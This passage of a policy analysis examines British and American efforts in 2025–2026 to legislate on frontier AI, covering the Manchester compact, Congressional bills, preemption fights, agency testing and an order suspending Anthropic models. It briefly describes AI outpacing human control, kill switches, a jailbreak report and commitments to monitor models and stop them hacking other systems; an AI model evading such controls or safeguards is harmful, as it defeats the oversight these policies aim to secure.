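The argument from growth has mattered more politically. Both Labour prime ministers have wanted AI investment, and according to IBTimes UK, the government aims to make Britain Europe's leading destination for it. The committee used growth to argue for safeguards, saying they would help because small firms adopt a technology more readily when they trust it. Using productivity estimates from the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, it calculated that AI could leave the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That is an estimate of what AI might add, and it doesn't show whether regulation would increase or reduce the gain.

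Neither side has offered much evidence about the narrow law in the manifesto. Rules for a handful of mostly American developers would affect few British businesses directly, so the growth argument seems stronger against a comprehensive act than against this one. Not all company leaders oppose legislation. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined principles for an AI law that included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

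The human rights committee's objection about existing regulators is difficult to answer for frontier models. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner can act when a product breaks the rules in their fields, but neither was set up to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The international argument is partly practical and partly about relations with Washington. Narayan pointed out that developers increasingly distribute capable models openly, so no country can protect itself by acting alone. Darren Jones, who served in Starmer's Cabinet, wrote in September 2026 that Britain's special access to American models through AISI is one reason ministers will want to stay "in lock step" with Washington. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* quotes Jones in a report on a Finnish-led declaration in favour of compulsory testing before release. More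 than 20 countries supported the declaration, including Germany and Canada, but Britain had not signed it.

Burnham, who was about to meet Trump for the first time, said he wanted to reassure him that Britain would look for a "sweet spot" between gloom about AI and embracing it without guardrails. If AISI's access depends on American goodwill, the institute could lose some of the access it is now freely given if testing became compulsory. But the Anthropic report suggests that goodwill doesn't guarantee access. Jones himself thought Britain could sign the declaration and then negotiate with the United States over how to apply it.

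Public opinion has put little pressure on ministers, although City AM cited a YouGov poll in which 96% of respondents wanted audits of powerful systems and 90% wanted the authorities to approve frontier models before training. Such a poll does not measure how much people would mind going without these measures. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, blames AI companies for lobbying governments to stall. If company pressure had stopped a British bill, that would be a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, but Miotti's remark does not establish that it did.

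The "competing priorities" explanation needs less proof, but it doesn't rule out that the government avoided legislating. Ministers had made the promise themselves. Unlike Canada's Liberals, they had a majority in the Commons, so they could have introduced a frontier bill and expected it to pass there. They also found time for other AI measures, including a ban on using AI to create intimate images of people without their consent, which Narayan listed among his achievements.

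### The Manchester compact

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. In it, AISI said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The institute believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was "highly uncertain". It also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

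Burnham's more immediate reason for concern was a cyberattack the previous week that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take services offline. He said the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, although investigators had not established who was responsible. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

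The transcript in Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the chair of the business committee, records four principles:

- People should keep control of AI at every level, and be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks.
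- AI should do as much good as possible, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Two of these closely match weaknesses identified in the committee's report: the lack of compulsory incident reporting and the lack of independent verification. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept them, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the laboratories and that some of them also thought governments needed to intervene.

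He intends to turn the principles into an agreement called the Manchester compact when Britain leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Leaders would approve it at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the preceding G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee to oversee domestic AI policy. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also mentions £500 million in the Budget for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

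An agreement in Manchester would come more than three years after the King's Speech that first mentioned legislation. It would also need the support of the United States, whose president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The business committee had already asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months, with milestones and a minister responsible for each. It had also warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

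The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects press reactions that credit Burnham with a real change of mind, although one commentator thought taking so long reflected badly on him. The attack on the benefits department drew attention to the problem as Birkland's focusing events do, and the business committee had published a detailed proposal twelve days earlier. But ministers had no published draft of their own, of the kind Congress already had when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

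Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. But the only legislation in Downing Street's announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would impose stricter security rules on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government's description of the bill includes no requirement for developers to submit models to AISI.

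## The United States Congress: many bills and no vote on a frontier safety law

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill without the President's help, so Americans have had many draft laws on frontier AI while British campaigners waited for a first one. By early December 2026, neither the House nor the Senate had voted on a bill to set safety duties for frontier developers. Congress passes very little of what its members introduce, so the lack of a vote is weaker evidence of avoidance than it may seem.

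### How few bills become law

LegiScan's legislative tracker, *US Congress Legislature*, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress, of which 275 (about 1.4%) were completed. The share was 2.8% in 2009–2010. By mid-November 2026, the current Congress had completed 140 of 19,835 measures, or 0.7%, with some weeks left. These totals may include resolutions, most of which never become law, so the rates for bills alone could be somewhat higher. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reports that the 2023–2024 Congress passed fewer laws than any other since at least the 1980s.

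A bill that passes one chamber of Congress can still die in the other without any action. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed bills through three Congresses between 2017 and 2023. More than 700 House-passed bills reached the Senate in each, and between 56% and 61% of them died there without action. The number of Senate bills that got past the committee stage and then became law inside a larger package rose from 36 in the first of these Congresses to 102 in the third. A frontier AI rule might therefore pass as a few pages of the annual defence bill, and a count of separate AI bills would not include it.

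Some other AI bills from the same years got further. Congress enacted the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI deepfakes, in May 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of these deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). So Congress can legislate on AI when the harm has identifiable victims. Bills on frontier models are meant to prevent harms that mostly haven't happened, and they would impose costs on some of the country's most valuable companies.

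### From private forums to a testing bill

In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published a short framework that proposed an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. They narrowed the proposal before any committee voted on it. Their 2025 bill replaced licensing with tests run by the Department of Energy.

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums", at which executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups briefed senators in private. Hawley objected to excluding the public. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that recommended $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left existing committees to write the laws. It asked committees to work out when a requirement for pre-deployment testing would be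 justified.

Schumer, who had the most control over the Senate's schedule, had referred the matter to the committees. The forums and the roadmap had taken about eight months, and the committees had less time than that before the Congress ended. Schumer could reasonably say that few senators understood the technology in 2023 and that committees know their subjects best. But the roadmap did not set a date for deciding on testing, so the committees missed no deadline when they made no decision.

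In February 2024 the House set up a task force on AI with 12 members from each party, chaired by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations and favoured gradual changes through existing regulators over a single AI law. The report appeared about two weeks before the Congress ended, too late for that Congress to act on it. The task force did leave the House with members who knew the subject, and both chairs later wrote bills on frontier AI.

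John Thune, a Republican who later became majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, got a broader bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in those years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The bill never became law, but it was the starting point for the Senate's main negotiations in 2026.

### How preemption became the price of a deal

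Republicans first tried to override state AI laws without offering federal safety rules in return. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Some of its supporters, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so the margin overstates the opposition.

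IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* observed that both sides took the moratorium's defeat as proof that they had been right. Obernolte had supported the moratorium because he thought it would give Congress time to decide what to do about AI. His critics could answer that a ten-year pause on state laws would also remove much of the pressure on Congress to decide.

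President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws himself, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration still needed a court or Congress. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation. According to the Associated Press's summary, Congress should protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. The summary does not mention testing frontier models.

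A preemption law needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, according to *AI Tech Brief*. Democrats could ask for binding federal duties in exchange. Such a deal would give companies one set of rules instead of fifty and safety advocates rules that applied nationwide.

The exchange is riskier for the advocates, because they would give up existing state laws for a federal duty that could turn out to be weak or that an unsympathetic administration could decline to enforce. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told colleagues that she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, which left open how strong it would have to be. The proposals so far have offered quite different terms.

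| Proposal | Effect on state laws | New federal duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocks state AI regulation for ten years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and possible loss of broadband money | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
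| Senate draft, September 2026 | Blocks state laws on certain risks from AI models | Reasonable precautions against catastrophe, with government testing |
| FRONTIER Act as reworked, November 2026 | Overrides only state laws that are less strict | Wider incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build new models |

The last version would make the federal law a minimum, so states could still set stricter rules. Advocates prefer this, but it gives companies much less of what they wanted from preemption.

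Unsuccessful attempts at preemption may also have limited the number of states that regulated AI, as Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests. That would be a case of anticipated reactions, though a state can also hold back because its own legislators dislike a bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). People in Washington had been expecting a draft from Obernolte for weeks. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* mentions a rumour that he had worked with the White House on its priorities, though it was unclear how closely.

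On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill from the same project, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and model cards, which are public summaries of what a model can do and how its developer tested it. One sponsor, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said the break-in was the sort of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

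The bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess the companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. Because that threshold is high, break-ins like those of 2026, which did modest damage, would more likely lead to a report than to a suspension.

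The bill's sponsors presented it as a compromise. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it "not perfect" but said Congress needed something that could pass before the session ended. Trahan said it should be only a start. She also preferred putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public can see the work, to putting it in the national security agencies.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. The preemption clause had put off some Democrats and safety advocates.

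After the election, Trahan began to rewrite it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. One new part covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Companies would have to disclose such work and submit it to audits. The new version should be easier to pass in a Democratic House, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Obernolte's support was one of the few things that might have helped secure either.

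### The Senate talks

Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, negotiated a separate Senate bill but had not introduced it by late September. Its contents are known mainly from aides and lobbyists. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and to let the company challenge that decision in federal court.

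A few days later Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a product. Reuters couldn't find out what would count as "reasonable". The term is common in American negligence law, where courts define it case by case. Using it would spare Congress from writing technical rules that go out of date. But a new technology has few cases and no settled professional standards, so developers might not know for years what the law required.

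Semafor reported on 11 September that the senators disagreed over how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The bill was still the most likely route to a law that year. On 15 September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters he saw no solution that would get a vote soon, and several senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch that day. By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that".

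Cruz gave the lack of a bipartisan agreement as his reason. He needed one to get 60 votes on the Senate floor, but not to hold a committee markup, where the majority party can usually win a vote alone. A markup would have put a text and the objections to it on record. Perhaps he had the common and sensible worry that a party-line vote would harden positions. The President had also just suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new AI rules, so Republicans had little reason to cast a difficult vote for one.

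### Kill switches and a ban on superintelligence

Other members offered simpler measures. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned on 16 September to ask the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which skips committee and debate but fails if a single senator objects. He told Semafor that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably during the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

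Kennedy's bill would leave control of the shutdown switch with the companies. Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced a House version in July that would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company can be trusted to stop a model that is damaging its own servers, but it might hesitate to shut down a profitable service because of a risk to other people. A government order would solve that problem but give officials a power they could misuse.

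On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. A summary of the bill defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government. The first half of the definition could be hard to apply, since models already beat most people at some tasks and fail at others. Sanders said in December that Congress should treat AI development as a national emergency.

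Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the mildest of these measures, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Under it, Congress would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, for guidelines on how organisations can track and control AI agents. Congress would again leave the details to an agency, and the guidelines would be voluntary unless another law made them compulsory.

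*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes two senators who were asked why none of this was moving. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Warner's explanation resembles Birkland's theory of focusing events, but he gave it eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. If the summer's break-ins were not enough to prompt action, it is unclear what would be, short of serious harm.

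### The case against the bills

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the industry could "self-police", that its fears about human extinction were overstated and that Congress should not rush. He also said the United States would lose its edge to China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. Trump also preferred self-policing, and signed the voluntary accord with six company heads later that month.

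The China argument is strongest against the Sanders ban, which would stop American companies but not Chinese ones. It is weaker against audits and incident reports, which let development continue. Its strength against the Senate draft is in between, since blocking a release could delay a leading model for months. Thune, who leads the President's party in the Senate, thought Congress could guard against the most serious threats without weakening the country's position in the race.

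Critics also fear that regulation would slow innovation and burden small firms. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to meet this objection by applying its duties only to companies that spend heavily on AI research, which would exempt start-ups. This largely answers the concern about small firms, but the leading companies might still move more slowly.

Trump said existing criminal and regulatory powers over the companies were already "tremendous". Prosecutors can charge someone after a cyberattack, but criminal law does not require a company to submit a model for testing beforehand or report a near miss, as most of the bills would. Hawley argued that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that a law would ensure it continued.

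Opponents are also suspicious of the companies' motives. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that AI development should slow down. OpenAI called for national rules, and Anthropic had drafted its own bill. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat and Barack Obama's former chief of staff, was equally surprised and said no industry or chief executive had ever asked him for regulation.

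A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule. Large developers can afford auditors more easily than a new competitor can, and most would rather follow one federal law than many state ones. Legislators can check a bill's text for such advantages without deciding whether an executive is sincere. For instance, exempting small developers makes it harder for large ones to use the law to keep them out, though a start-up that grows will eventually lose the exemption.

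Tillis, the retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax" but wanted industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then make binding. This would use the companies' knowledge, but it would also let them choose the starting point, and Congress would still need enough votes to turn their rules into law.

Johnson's warning about haste is partly reasonable, since the FRONTIER Act was less than two months old and would let officials halt a company's work. But Congress usually examines a new bill by holding hearings, and in mid-September the House had one week left before its election break.

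### Voters, witnesses and money

In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". An NBC exit poll in November found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in more than half of voters' choice of candidate. Because the question combined AI with data centres, that figure may include voters who were angry about a new data centre's effect on electricity bills but had no view on pre-deployment testing.

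Testifying at congressional hearings is one of several ways companies make their case. Stanford HAI counted 102 AI-related witnesses at these hearings in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry supplied 37% of them, more than any other group and more than twice the universities' 15%. Testifying does not give companies control over the result, and a committee that wants to know how frontier models work has to ask the people who build them.

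The industry also spends money on elections. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by early December 2025 to oppose state AI regulation and support sympathetic candidates. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future's stated target was state rather than federal law, which fits the industry's interest in preemption.

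The sum is large enough to frighten a legislator whose seat is at risk, but nobody has shown that it led a senator to drop a frontier bill. The President's opposition and the 60-vote rule would probably have stopped these bills in 2026 even without Leading the Future.

### Which committee gets the bill

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. By early December, Democratic leaders had not decided whether to create a new committee for AI.

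Each chamber's rules divide subjects among its permanent committees, usually along the lines of the departments they oversee. Frontier AI falls under several committees, since audits run by the Commerce Department, tests run by the Energy Department and shutdown orders from Homeland Security would involve different ones. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space and Technology, each for the parts within its jurisdiction. The Speaker can limit how long the second committee has, but the referral left that period to be decided later. Each additional committee adds a chair who can ask for changes or let the bill wait.

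Committee chairs have a strong reason to defend their jurisdictions, because giving up a prominent subject would reduce their influence. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, would not rule out a select committee on AI. A select committee is one that a chamber creates for a single subject. In November Semafor reported that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a select committee on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

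In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea. A dispute that week showed how committees protect their claim to a subject. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on House Intelligence, complained that its Republican chairman's decision had left the committee out of interviews with the head of Nvidia, the AI chip maker (Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

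A new committee could bring the experts, evidence and drafting together, but whether it speeds up a law depends on whether it can send bills to the floor. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected, and the new committee got no power to write legislation. The climate bill that passed the House two years later came from Energy and Commerce, after Henry Waxman had replaced Dingell as its chair. An AI panel with the same limits could hold useful hearings, but it would add a stage to the process without removing any.

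In a letter two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked party leaders to choose chairs for the existing committees who would support binding safeguards, oppose preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from technology super PACs (Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). Cantwell has asked for strong federal standards and independent testing, and The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists her as the expected chair of Senate Commerce. Zoe Lofgren, the likely chair of House Science, named AI, quantum technology and fusion as her three legislative priorities but thought politics might make AI the hardest, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

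### The last weeks of the Congress

The lame-duck session did take up AI, but it mostly considered who may buy American chips. Members of both parties were campaigning to add export controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding some restrictions, and at the start of December members were still circulating possible texts.

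These controls could slow Chinese developers, but they would not require an American company to test a model or report an accident. Congress was short of time for both subjects, but the chip proposals had the support of both House leaders and a must-pass bill to carry them, while the frontier safety bills had neither. By 4 December, according to the Associated Press, members had reached no clear consensus on which ideas to include in a final law or whether it should override state rules.

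More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond to incidents. Caucuses are informal and can't send a bill to the floor. Outside Congress, a new group, Irreplaceable, started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. Its director argued that a pause would give legislators time to write a good law.

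Any frontier bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, was more hopeful than a year earlier, because the public was paying attention and state laws were putting pressure on Congress. Ending a filibuster will be easier, since a united Democratic party will need only four Republican senators. If Trump vetoes the bill and everyone votes, overriding him would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

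## United States agencies: a reporting rule left unfinished and voluntary agreements in its place

Federal agencies can regulate AI without new legislation if an existing law gives them the power. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require frontier developers to report to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary agreements, although in June 2026 it ordered one company to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models.

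### Quarterly reports on the largest models

Biden first obtained safety promises from 15 AI companies. The White House (2023) called these promises "an important bridge to government action". On 30 October 2023, he then signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill later used. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

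Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the government direct industry towards defence needs. One section lets officials survey companies about the industries that defence depends on. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, tried out a survey in early 2024. That July the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed every action due within 270 days of the order. The bureau published its proposal for a standing rule on 11 September. Each quarter, a company would have to tell the bureau if it had trained a model above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would cover:

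- the company's training and development work, and how it protected that work from intruders;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them against theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous;
- other information about the model's safety and reliability.

The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies. The rule would have given the government regular information about the most capable models, including those not yet released, but it would not have required any particular test or allowed officials to block a release.

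### Comments, and an ending without a decision

American agencies usually have to take public comments on a draft rule and answer significant objections in the final version, a procedure called "notice and comment". The Defense Production Act has its own version, which requires a comment period of at least 30 days. The bureau allowed the minimum, closing comments on 11 October 2024.

Industry's objections were mostly practical. Trade associations thought quarterly reports were too frequent, and wanted narrower questions and stronger protection for details that a competitor or hacker could exploit. The act already makes survey answers confidential in most circumstances, but a government file on how every leading developer guards its models would still attract spies. Free-market critics and many Republicans disputed the legal basis, arguing that Congress had written the act for defence production,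 not for supervising a commercial technology. The bureau had long used the same power to study other industries, though usually through one-off surveys rather than a permanent reporting requirement.

The bureau had 101 days between the end of the comment period and the change of president, which was short even for the mostly routine rules that Yackee and Yackee studied. Finishing in time might not have saved the rule, because a new Congress can repeal recent rules by simple majority, and Republicans had just won both chambers.

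In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they accused of hindering innovation and imposing "radical left-wing ideas" (The National, 2026). Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy.

The bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule or published a notice withdrawing the proposal. Trump had openly rejected Biden's order, but nobody publicly decided whether to keep the rule. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so his administration could have finished the rule, or written a milder one, without the order. The bureau might have responded to commenters' objections to quarterly reports by requiring annual ones, but it never had to say which objections it accepted.

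### A testing body with three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine their models before release. Like its British counterpart, it had no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

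Both parties considered the institute important, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), but it narrowly escaped major cuts in early 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a statement criticising "censorship and regulations". CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that it would continue to evaluate models. A statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published that week in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission".

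NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of the institute's consortium of outside organisations in May 2026. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes the consortium's new priorities as measurement, innovation and adoption. Later that year the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently because Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

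The centre's work changed little when it was renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists among its tasks testing models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Testing still depends on voluntary agreements, and developers can stop cooperating at any time, so the centre has a reason to avoid antagonising them. It is also industry's main contact in the government and has the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It has far less money than Britain's AISI.

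### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration moved closer to pre-deployment testing on 2 June 2026, when the President signed Executive Order 14409. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Under the order, the National Security Agency would run classified tests of the models' abilities, and developers could volunteer their models for government review. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), thought the reviews might build on the testing centre's existing work.

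Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Mitchell describes the May version as broader than the one he signed, whereas Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical.

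BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, finds two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The signed order adds the commerce secretary to the officials the government must consult. It also gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The draft had set 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

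This is better evidence of company influence than most delays provide, because there is a draft, a reported intervention and a weaker final text. But the delay lasted only 12 days, and the administration kept the review, though the companies appear to have won a shorter review period.

### Anthropic's models go offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration showed that it could also compel a developer to act. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly establish each user's nationality.

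Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The department reportedly acted after Amazon gave the administration a report on a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) says the White House also feared China could get access to Mythos 5.

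Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying the method essentially consisted of asking a model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the only vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic had a product to defend, but the government published neither its evidence nor the letter, so outsiders had little to compare the company's account with.

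Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal authority for the order. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. American export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain how the order reached Anthropic's own staff. The order was broader than earlier letters because it cut off all foreign nationals from models that had faced no export restrictions before.

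Anthropic complied and said it was trying to restore access. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### The White House accord

The next major measure was voluntary. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of oversight:

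1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and make sure that staff fix any problems.

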